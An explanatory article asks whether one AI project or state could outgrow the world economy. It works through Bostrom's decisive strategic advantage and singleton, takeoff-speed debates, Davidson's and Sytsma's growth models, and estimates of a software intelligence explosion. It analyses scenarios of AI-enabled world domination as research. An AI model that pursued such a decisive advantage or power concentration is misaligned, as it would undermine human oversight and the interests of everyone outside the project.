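# Could a single AI project rapidly outgrow the world economy, and how could rivals and governments respond?

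## What would it mean for one AI project to outgrow everyone else?

An artificial intelligence (AI) project has a unilateral economic lead when it produces more than everyone else in the world combined, having grown mainly through trade and investment and too fast for others to adjust. A project here means one organisation under one command that develops AI at or near the highest capability of its time. It may be a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, a joint venture or a state programme. No organisation has ever come close to such a lead. The idea is part of a longer debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Whoever had AGI first could run a very large number of copies as researchers, engineers and managers, and some writers think the owner could reinvest the proceeds so quickly that nobody else would catch up.

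The threshold is half of world output because a producer below it is still smaller than all the others trading among themselves, who could in principle pool their efforts and outgrow it. Speed matters because a lead that took fifty years to build would give rivals time to copy the product, customers time to find a second supplier, and legislatures time to pass laws.

Outgrowing everyone else does not, by definition, require force. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, describes growth as a way to gain dominance without aggression towards other countries or breaking international norms. Growth could still lead to conflict, since factories that make robots can also make weapons.

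Dominating a market is much less than outgrowing everyone else. A company can hold 90% of the web search market, yet account for a tiny share of world output and still buy its electricity, machines and buildings from other firms. Even a far more capable product would not necessarily change this. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, pointed out that copies of one AI program could together do more valuable work than the rest of humanity while many parties controlled the copies. She called this the usual outcome for new technologies.

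Whether the leader is a company or a country also matters a great deal. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, so it would have to double its share to reach half. A company starts from a fraction of one per cent, owns few factories, and is subject to a government that can watch it and, if alarmed, take it over. For that last reason, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) ranks a private company as the least likely kind of AGI project to end up governing the world, behind a single government's project and a consortium of governments. Davidson stresses that companies do have one advantage, which is that a company can refuse a sale that would give its technology away, whereas a country contains many firms competing to make that sale. A state programme has the single command of a company as well as the police and tax powers of a state.

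### Bostrom's argument about gaps and speed

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) asked the broader question of whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project would have this advantage whether or not it used it. If it used the advantage to suppress all competitors, it would create what Bostrom called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. An economic lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage, but a project with a sufficiently superior weapon might gain one with only a small economy. Even a project that made most of the world's goods might lack one if it still faced states with nuclear missiles.

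Bostrom's answer depends on how much time separates the leading project from the next and how long the takeoff lasts. The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. If it lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. For takeoffs of intermediate length, either outcome is possible.

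To estimate how far a leading project might be ahead of its nearest rival, Nick Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile. The nearest rival was between one month and sixty months behind, and about four years behind on the fission bomb. Those lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. They give only a rough idea of what is normal, because they come from a handful of contests between superpowers, and in many of those the country that was behind used espionage to catch up sooner.

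A project can also pull away during the takeoff itself. Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here, I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimisation power", or quality-weighted design effort, that goes into improving it, and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. At first people supply nearly all of O. At what he called the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and from then on each gain in I also raises O. If the system supplies all the effort, growth is exponential when R is constant and faster than exponential when R falls as I rises. In his worked example, a system's capability doubles every 18 months under steady human effort. After the crossover, it doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 18 months of the crossover.

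A modest head start could become decisive. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before the follower. The leader finishes in month twelve, but the follower doesn't reach its own crossover until month fifteen. Although the two takeoffs overlap for six months, the leader has superintelligence for three months before the follower's rapid progress begins.

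The example uses assumed numbers, and Bostrom offered his growth curves as illustrations. Nobody knows how recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, behaves above the human level. The curves also describe a mind improving its own software. An economic lead depends on building computers or manufacturing equipment, and Bostrom allowed that growth would take longer where it required either.

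He also saw forces that would hold a leader back. Followers can copy the leader's work, which is cheaper than inventing their own. Governments can tax a leader, expropriate it or break it up under competition law. But he doubted that copying must hold a leader back more as its lead grows. A laboratory that falls too far behind may no longer understand what it is trying to copy.

### Sudden or gradual

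Much of the later argument is about which kind of takeoff to expect. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on world output rather than a measure of intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than recent growth, since doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, while countries have lately taken something like thirty years to double their output. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has compared Christiano's test with the historical record.

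Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks one project may suddenly race ahead of everyone else. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the typical scenario, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. The economist Robin Hanson expects instead that the world economy will grow together, with no one project far in front. In a passage that Grace quotes, he recalled that in nine years of AI research he had never seen the choice of one reasonable system architecture over another make a huge difference. In his experience, progress came from getting many details right, and no single team has an obvious monopoly on those details.

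Christiano expects growth to be gradual and widely shared. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds AGI itself, and that this earlier version will already have transformed the economy. The first AGI would then compete with many systems nearly as capable. In a 2014 guest contribution to Grace's commentary, he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

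Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in 2019 that a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) was possible even if growth was gradual. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew the central step of that argument because a head start measured in months shrinks when everyone speeds up. He still thought that a company initially doing 30% of the relevant research would probably have a large enough lead. Davidson finds it plausible that a country or trading bloc could outgrow the rest if it worked hard to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a company is unlikely to do the same, but calls the possibility "surprisingly plausible". He describes these conclusions as speculative and tentative.

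The disagreement is narrower for countries than for companies. In a remark that Kokotajlo quotes, Christiano granted that a major world power might well pull ahead technologically and eventually be able to win a war easily, but he doubted that a smaller body such as a corporation could do so. The industry has so far moved away from the scenario of a small team with little computing power. Anthropic alone reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in autumn 2026, nearly all of it for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A much cheaper method, which nobody has yet found, could make the small-team scenario plausible again.

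### Four conditions

Between a better AI model and most of the world's output lie four conditions, and a project has to meet all of them:

1. It gains a lead in AI.
2. The lead lasts long enough to be of use.
3. The project turns the lead into physical production, which means factories, machines, power plants and the robots or people to run them.
4. Nobody stops it: neither its own government, nor rival companies, nor other countries.

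Hanson doubts that any project will meet the first condition by a wide margin. Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about the second. Davidson is hesitant about companies on all four, because a company would need a monopoly on frontier AI and would have to build industry extraordinarily fast without its government intervening.

The four conditions are not independent. If each had an even chance, the chance of all four holding could therefore be higher or lower than the one in sixteen that independence would give. A very large lead in AI should help with designing factories and leave opponents less time to react. But factories are hard to hide, so building them on the necessary scale would alert the governments and rivals that must stay passive for the fourth condition to hold.

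### How far away is half of the world's output?

AI companies usually describe their size by "run-rate revenue", which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve (Simon Willison, 2026). It shows the current pace of sales, not what a company took in over a year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The United States produces about $32 trillion a year and the world about $125 trillion, so Anthropic's run-rate revenue equals about 0.25% of American output and 0.065% of the world's, and OpenAI's about 0.16% and 0.04%.

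Half of world output is $62.5 trillion, roughly 770 times Anthropic's run-rate, so the company would need about 9.6 doublings to reach it. This assumes that world output stays constant while Anthropic takes a growing share. If Anthropic's output were instead added to everyone else's, it would have to match the full $125 trillion, which takes one more doubling. Google's parent, Alphabet, is larger, with 2025 revenue above $400 billion, mostly from advertising, and would need a little over two fewer doublings.

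Anthropic's revenue has recently doubled several times. Its run-rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $47 billion in May 2026, doubling in less than two months. From May to October the doubling time lengthened to about seven months. Ten more doublings would take a year and a half at the earlier pace and five and a half years at the later one. Neither figure is a forecast. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company has cautioned investors that growth may slow sharply. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose by nearly 50%, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, but its annualised revenue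 then stayed flat for two months. Growth is also limited because customers pay for AI out of what they earn, so a company cannot reach half of world output just by selling models to the other half. It would eventually have to start producing other things.

Revenue also overstates what an AI company produces. Gross domestic product, the usual measure of an economy's output, counts value added, which is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms to make it. Without that subtraction, statisticians would count the same computer chip three times: when its maker sold it, in the price of data-centre services and in the price of an AI subscription. For AI companies the subtraction is large. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 against operating expenses of $17.5 billion, and Nolan traces the swing to a loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. Rijo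 (2026) found in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the company owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. Value added can still be positive when a company makes an operating loss, because it includes wages. But if, purely for illustration, value added were a quarter of revenue, Anthropic would be two doublings further from the goal.

In another respect, revenue understates what the technology does. Customers often gain more from a model than they pay for it, and competition widens the gap. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. The extra value appears in output that the customers control, so it does not bring the company closer to outproducing them. If a project instead kept its best models for its own laboratories and factories, its sales might stay flat while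 its capacity to produce grew, and anyone who judged it by revenue would notice the growth late.

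## Why might the largest AI economy keep pulling ahead?

A project that needs ten doublings to reach half of world output can get there only if it doubles more often than everyone else. When two economies grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between them stays fixed, so an economy eight times the size of another will still be eight times its size a century later.

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that AGI could end this stability. His argument is about countries rather than companies, and his definition of AGI includes physical work, so robots as well as software can replace people. Growth would then speed up over time, and on a path of accelerating growth the larger economy grows faster. The leader's share of the world's output would therefore keep rising until it passed 99%. This theoretical argument starts from a world in which countries neither trade nor copy each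 other. Davidson then asks how much of the conclusion still holds when they do.

### How growth could come to depend on size

An economy can invest in more machines, but this investment doesn't make its population grow faster. Once there are too few people to run all the machines, each extra one adds less output than the one before. AI and robots would remove that limit by doing the work of additional people. The economy could spend its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend on more chips and robots.

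That loop makes growth fast, but it does not by itself make growth accelerate. Acceleration depends on returns to scale, meaning how much output rises when all the inputs double. If output exactly doubles, the economy moves to a higher growth rate and stays there. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models an economy of this kind with no technological progress. Its output can grow by more than 30% a year if an AI that replaces one worker costs about $15,000 and the economy invests at least a fifth of what it produces. But two such economies with the same technology and saving rate would both grow at that speed, so the ratio of their sizes would stay the same.

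For growth to accelerate, doubling the inputs has to more than double the output. Ideas make this possible, since every factory can use an invention once somebody has made it. Erdil and Besiroglu also set out a model with research in it:

Y = A K^β

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is the stock of capital, including AI workers, and β measures how strongly output responds to more capital. Research raises A, but ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Growth accelerates if β and the returns to research add up to more than 1. Earlier estimates of the returns to research in the American economy are about 0.32, so any β above 0.68 would be enough. A β of 1 would mean that a second identical factory adds as much as the first. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this a relatively strong argument, but they warn that it applies growth models far beyond the conditions in which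 economists have tested them.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a related condition for an economy with several research sectors. Growth becomes explosive when two feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas: better technology in one sector speeds up research in the others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which the model's output becomes infinite. In their review of the economic theory, Trammell and Korinek put more weight on production. They find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could build more machines, but might not if only research were automated.

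### A worked example

Davidson draws his growth curves from one equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is an economy's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 1 and the follower with 0.5:

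| kt | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 |

If k is 0.03 per year, the leader starts out growing 3% a year. The ratio takes thirty years to rise from 2 to 11, but only three more to reach 101. The equation gives the leader infinite output at kt = 1, which is impossible. Davidson expects growth to stop at the limits of technology, so the curve can only describe growth before that point.

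The follower grows along the same path as the leader, only later. In Davidson's example, the leader produces 50% more than the follower and both grow by 3% a year, which puts the leader about 14 years ahead. If both economies later double every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large as the follower. He concludes that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything. He thinks this is possible, and that the stock of factories and robots might double in weeks at the limits of technology.

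### Why the leader needs more than half

Larger economies do not consistently grow faster today. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, but it does not grow eight times as fast. The two countries trade, and each uses the other's goods and knowledge. Davidson accepts that, with trade, his argument predicts faster growth for the larger trading bloc rather than the larger country. Suppose the United States stopped trading while everyone else traded among themselves with equally good AI. Under his equation, the American share of world output would fall from 25% to 10% by the time the rest of the world had quadrupled its output.

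A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else on its own. Davidson doubts that a country could reach that share by bargaining with the others. A country whose share would shrink if the talks failed has little to bargain with, and the obvious fair deal would split the gains so that everyone's share stayed the same. The United States has not gained a majority of world output through trade over the past hundred years.

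An alliance may already have one. Davidson lists the United States at about 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, the United Kingdom at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%, which makes 50.5%. The bloc would lose its majority if Canada alone left. A majority that thin also needs an enormous amount of growth before it matters. If the leader starts out r times as large as the rest and then grows G-fold, Davidson's equation gives a new ratio of

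1 + G(r − 1)

For the alliance, r is 1.02. It would be only twice as large as the rest after growing fifty-fold, and would have to grow about 445-fold to become ten times as large. A country with 60% of world output starts at a ratio of 1.5 and would reach ten to one after growing 18-fold. The side with more than half of world output pulls ahead, but how far ahead it gets depends on how much growth is left before physical limits set in.

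A company starts below that mark, with less than 0.1% of world output. If it relied on its own resources, it would fall further behind under this equation, so it would need advantages other than size to reach half of world output. In Davidson's scenario for a company, those advantages are a temporary monopoly on frontier AI and machinery that multiplies extremely quickly.

### What it would cost to break away

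The equation treats all output as interchangeable, but a growing economy needs specific goods that come from particular places. Davidson gives the example of computer chips, which depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on essential steps in several other countries. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more chips.

Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss. Suppose the United States has more than half of world output and stops trading, and output everywhere falls by two thirds. The United States would still have more than half and still be on course to outgrow the rest. Recovering the lost output would take about 1.6 doublings, which is nearly fifty years at the historical pace of one doubling every thirty years, but only nineteen months if output doubles every year. The leader might not even have to take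 the loss, because a credible threat to stop trading could win it a trade deal that preserves its lead. Davidson finds gradual decoupling especially plausible. Output would then keep rising, only more slowly than with full trade.

This depends heavily on his assumption that everyone loses equally. The countries outside could keep trading with one another, so they might well lose less. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production while the others lost one-third of theirs, its share would drop to about 43%, and the equation would then give the others the advantage. An alliance that included the Netherlands would keep ASML, but with 50.5% of world output, it could lose only slightly more than its rivals before its share fell below half.

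Members of an alliance may also distrust each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the bloc. Davidson answers that people sometimes take such risks, as when they stage a coup even though it sets a precedent for others, and that AI might help members make promises they cannot break. He finds two other replies more persuasive. A shared ideology such as democracy might unite the bloc, and no part of it would later have an equally strong reason to leave. And if the leader is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

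The reply about government is the stronger of the two, because allies who agree about democracy can still quarrel over money. It also applies better to a state programme than to a company, which relies on a government's courts and police to keep its property together.

### The comparison with Britain

Davidson uses the industrial revolution to show that a country could rise from a quarter of world output to well over half. He writes that Britain's share increased eightfold, and that a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. A footnote explains that he multiplied the ratio of American output to everyone else's, rather than the share itself. That ratio is now 1:3, so an eightfold increase would make it 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of world output. China, with a fifth of world output, would go from 1:4 to 8:4, or two-thirds.

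Another footnote dates Britain's rise from 1500 to 1900, and that is a generous definition of the industrial revolution, which began in the eighteenth century. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, allow a later starting point. They imply these British shares of world output:

| Year | British share |
|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% |
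| 1700 | 2.9% |
| 1820 | 5.2% |
| 1870 | 9.1% |
| 1913 | 8.3% |
| 1998 | 3.3% |

Between 1700 and 1870, Britain's share of world output rose only about threefold, and the ratio of British output to everyone else's rose 3.4-fold. The same increase in that ratio would bring the United States to 53% of world output, or China to 46%. Starting from 1820, the United States would reach only 38%. These results are rough, partly because Maddison's figures adjust for price differences between countries and the American share of 25% does not. Still, whether the comparison puts the United States above half of world output depends on the dates chosen.

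The history also fits poorly with the idea that size brings faster growth. In 1820 China's economy was more than six times as large as Britain's, and by 1913 the two were nearly equal. Britain gained on China because it had better technology. That is enough to show Davidson's point that a technological leader can greatly increase its share, but it doesn't support the further claim that the largest economy then keeps pulling away.

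Britain itself did not keep pulling ahead. In Maddison's figures, American output roughly matched Britain's in 1870 and was more than twice as large by 1913. According to *British Economic Growth and Development*, other countries had begun to copy Britain's industrial revolution by the late nineteenth century, and after 1870 they were bound to grow faster than Britain while they caught up. Davidson considers such copying the strongest objection to his argument.

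### Could space make a lead permanent?

Even a leader that prevented copying would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and the others would eventually catch up. It could stay ahead by using its lead to take something that they could not obtain later. Davidson mentions the high seas and patents, but his main candidate is sunlight. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could harness all of the Sun's energy might raise its output about a billionfold, if it did not run out of raw materials first.

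Suppose the United States produces 90% of world output and claims 90% of the solar system's energy. Even after other countries catch up technologically and can build the same machines, they will have only the remaining 10% of the energy to run them on, and the United States will keep its lead in resources permanently.

Space is less likely to create a lead. A country with 60% of world output may be able to claim only 60% of the new resources, which would leave everyone's share unchanged. This is especially likely if other countries realise that a country that took everything would dominate them completely. The leader would gain only if the race strongly favoured whoever started first, or if it could convince the others that it would respect their sovereignty whatever it owned in space. Davidson leaves open whether either is likely.

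His claim that outgrowing the world breaks no international norms is harder to defend if a country tries to take most of the solar system, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from appropriating celestial bodies. The country would need a new agreement or enough power to ignore the treaty.

### What most economists expect

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, close to the recent rate. In a scenario of rapid progress, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median forecast for the late 2040s was still only 3.5%, with a typical range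 of 1% to 7%. Specialists from AI companies and policy institutes gave a median of 5.3% for the same scenario.

The economists' most common reason was slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. The economists also cited ageing populations, falling immigration, trade wars, shortages of energy and chips, and the time it takes to build data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, adds that several economists doubted a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has.

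A further reason from economic theory is that the tasks people still perform can hold back all the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a growth model with this feature to American data. In their preliminary results, growth accelerates for at least fifty years, but it reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, output explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also expects the large gains to come only once machines do the vast majority of such tasks.

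*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide spread of growth forecasts largely to AI researchers expecting AGI when economists typically do not. Karger and colleagues found instead that, among the people they surveyed, beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the disagreement than beliefs about how fast AI would improve. But people are still better at some tasks in their rapid scenario, while Davidson assumes complete automation, so an economist could fully accept his argument and still forecast 3.5% growth for that scenario. Erdil and Besiroglu, who do consider full automation, think there is about an even chance this century of widespread automation followed by growth of more than 30% a year.

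How far a leader pulls ahead depends on which of these forecasts is right. The country in the earlier example starts out 50% larger than its follower and 14 years ahead. If growth settles at 3.5% a year, the same 14-year lead will make it about 60% larger. At 7%, the top of the economists' range, it will be two and a half times as large, and at 30%, about 37 times as large.

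## When does an early lead grow, and when does it fade?

Those ratios hold only if the follower stays 14 years behind. A follower that copies, hires and invests will narrow the gap, while a leader whose AI speeds up its own research will widen it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two economic blocs that use AGI to compete, to find out which effect is stronger.

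A decisive economic advantage, in Sytsma's sense, is a self-reinforcing lead that the follower cannot feasibly reverse in time, short of a large outside shock. The term describes a lead's trajectory rather than its size. It also implies less than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because a leader that is sure to stay richer may still be unable to coerce anyone. The blocs in the model are countries or alliances, so its results apply to a single company only by analogy.

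### Four gaps and three equations

The model tracks four differences between the leader and the follower: how good their AI is (the technology gap, Δx); how much work AI does in each economy (the deployment gap, Δz); the chips, data centres and power available to run it (the hardware gap, Δh); and output per person (the income gap, Δy).

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the two blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, and doubling the gap again makes it sixteenfold.

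Three equations describe how the gaps change:

dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range simulated |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades | 0 to 1 |
| λx | The effect of the technology gap on itself: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
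| λz | The rate at which the deployment gap closes as the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The rate at which the hardware gap closes as the follower builds | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology, through data and experience | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
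| μ | How strongly higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The leader learns only from AI it actually runs, so the technology equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. The term with τ applies only when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap.

Income depends on the technology and deployment gaps and on ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, the income gap is Δx + Δz, as long as there is enough hardware. If they respond slowly, capital closes only 7% to 12% of the remaining difference each year, and the income gap opens later.

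Some of the ranges are based on measurements. Sytsma based the lower end of λx on how fast research loses its value, λz on the spread of smartphones, and λh on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ runs from a few tenths of a per cent of world output, roughly today's spending on cloud infrastructure, to 10%, the level of a wartime effort. There is no evidence for β and ρ, so Sytsma let each range from no effect to a dominant one.

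### A test for whether the lead fades

Once the head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps depend only on each other:

dΔx/dt = λxΔx + βΔz

dΔz/dt = ρΔx + λzΔz

Suppose that both gaps change at the same steady rate s, so that dΔx/dt = sΔx and dΔz/dt = sΔz. Substituting these into the equations and cancelling the gaps gives

(s − λx)(s − λz) = βρ

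which is a quadratic equation with two solutions for s. They add up to λx + λz, and their product is λxλz − βρ. The lead fades only if both solutions are negative, and that requires a negative sum and a positive product:

λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ

Neither condition depends on the size of the head start. A larger head start makes a growing lead reach any given size sooner, but it cannot make a fading lead grow.

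If λx = λz = −0.2, each gap would halve in about three and a half years on its own. With β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, the lead fades because βρ (0.02) is less than λxλz (0.04). A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of 1, but that deployment gap can sustain a technology gap of only 0.5. The solutions for s are −0.34 and −0.06. The slower part of the gap takes about 12 years to halve, so feedback too weak to make a lead grow can still more than triple the time it lasts.

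If β and ρ rise to 0.3, a technology gap of 1 sustains a deployment gap of 1.5, which sustains a technology gap of 2.25. The larger solution for s is 0.1, so the gap doubles about every seven years. A leader that starts 50% ahead is 2.25 times as far along as its rival after seven years, five times after 14 and about 26 times after 21.

### Learning from use and reinvesting in hardware

In that last example, the lead grows even though the follower copies steadily and AI does no research of its own. Wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, and better AI gets used more widely. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel.

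The loop needs enough hardware to keep up with demand. When chips run short, the leader can deploy only as much AI as it has machines to run, and the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap in the technology equation. A shortage might seem to help the follower, but the richer bloc can buy more chips. If ordinary capital adjusts quickly, a lead can then grow whenever

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

With λx and λh both at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, the lead grows only if β exceeds 0.6. If the leader reinvests twice as strongly, raising μ to 0.1, β only has to exceed 0.2. Reinvestment alone is not enough, because when β is zero, extra chips increase output without improving the AI, and the follower catches up for all parameter values within Sytsma's ranges.

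### AI that improves AI

A lead can also grow because λx is positive, meaning that better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. If this happens without additional chips, it may lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace. Eth and Davidson analyse this possibility in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), starting from the moment when AI can do every task in AI research.

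They illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Ideas then get harder to find. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the next doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps needing 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings get shorter and shorter, and mathematically, infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

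Whether an early lead grows or fades depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that r matters much more once AI does the research, because it then determines the shape of the growth curve as well as its speed. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

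The value of r also determines what happens to a head start. Suppose the leader automates AI research six months before the follower, software takes a month to double at first, and neither side copies the other. For simplicity, assume the follower's software doesn't improve until the follower automates AI research too.

- If r is 0.7, the leader's software is about 14 times as good when the follower starts. Six months later the ratio is down to about 3, and a year after that it is below 2.
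- If r is 1, the leader is 64 times ahead when the follower starts and stays 64 times ahead.
- If r is 3, the leader reaches the physical limits of software in less than three months, before the follower has begun.

A 14-to-1 lead that lasts a few months could still matter if the leader used it to gain something durable, such as factories. Copying would shrink the ratio in all three cases. In Sytsma's terms, an r above 1 raises λx and copying lowers it, so if the follower copied fast enough, λx could stay negative even during a software intelligence explosion.

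Researchers estimate r by comparing how quickly software has improved with how quickly research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson report a median of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimate for computer chess is only 0.8. Eth and Davidson add an allowance for improvements that such data miss, including new abilities and better ways of using a finished model, and arrive at a best guess of roughly 1 to 4 for r.

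### Would experiments run short of computing power?

These estimates use data from years when laboratories were also buying far more chips, so some of the progress credited to extra researchers may have come from extra experiments. Assuming fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to about 0.5 to 2, which leaves the question open.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, make a larger correction. They estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on computing. If that share reflects how much computing contributes to progress, multiplying the researchers without adding chips has only a third of the effect, and r falls by a factor of three. Their central estimate of r for language models drops from about 1.9 to 0.6. They also think the underlying data are poor, partly because counts of published papers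 miss ideas that language-model researchers borrow from other fields.

Even this correction assumes that researchers can partly make up for missing chips. If they can't, progress soon depends on the chips alone. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought much more of it per employee. That suggests researchers and computing are good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. But frontier models also grew, and if a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a frontier model, each experiment became more expensive. On that assumption, the estimated elasticity is about zero and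 a software intelligence explosion becomes implausible.

The same 27 observations support both results, so the disagreement depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Eth and Davidson think they may be. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, and a large AI workforce could design experiments more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early. They also argue that with more efficient software, each experiment needs less computing power. Whitfill and Wu's analysis weakens this last point if experiments must stay close to the frontier, because the same efficiency gain also makes the frontier model more powerful, so a company can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

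*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists further possible bottlenecks, including people to do tasks that AI cannot and computing power to train new models. Training a frontier model can take months, and no feedback loop can run faster than its slowest necessary step. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run.

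The most recent estimate of r is almost exactly at the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that an explosion requires fast enough growth in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. The share of tasks appears to be growing fast enough. Efficiency has been rising about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it does not answer Ho and Whitfill's argument.

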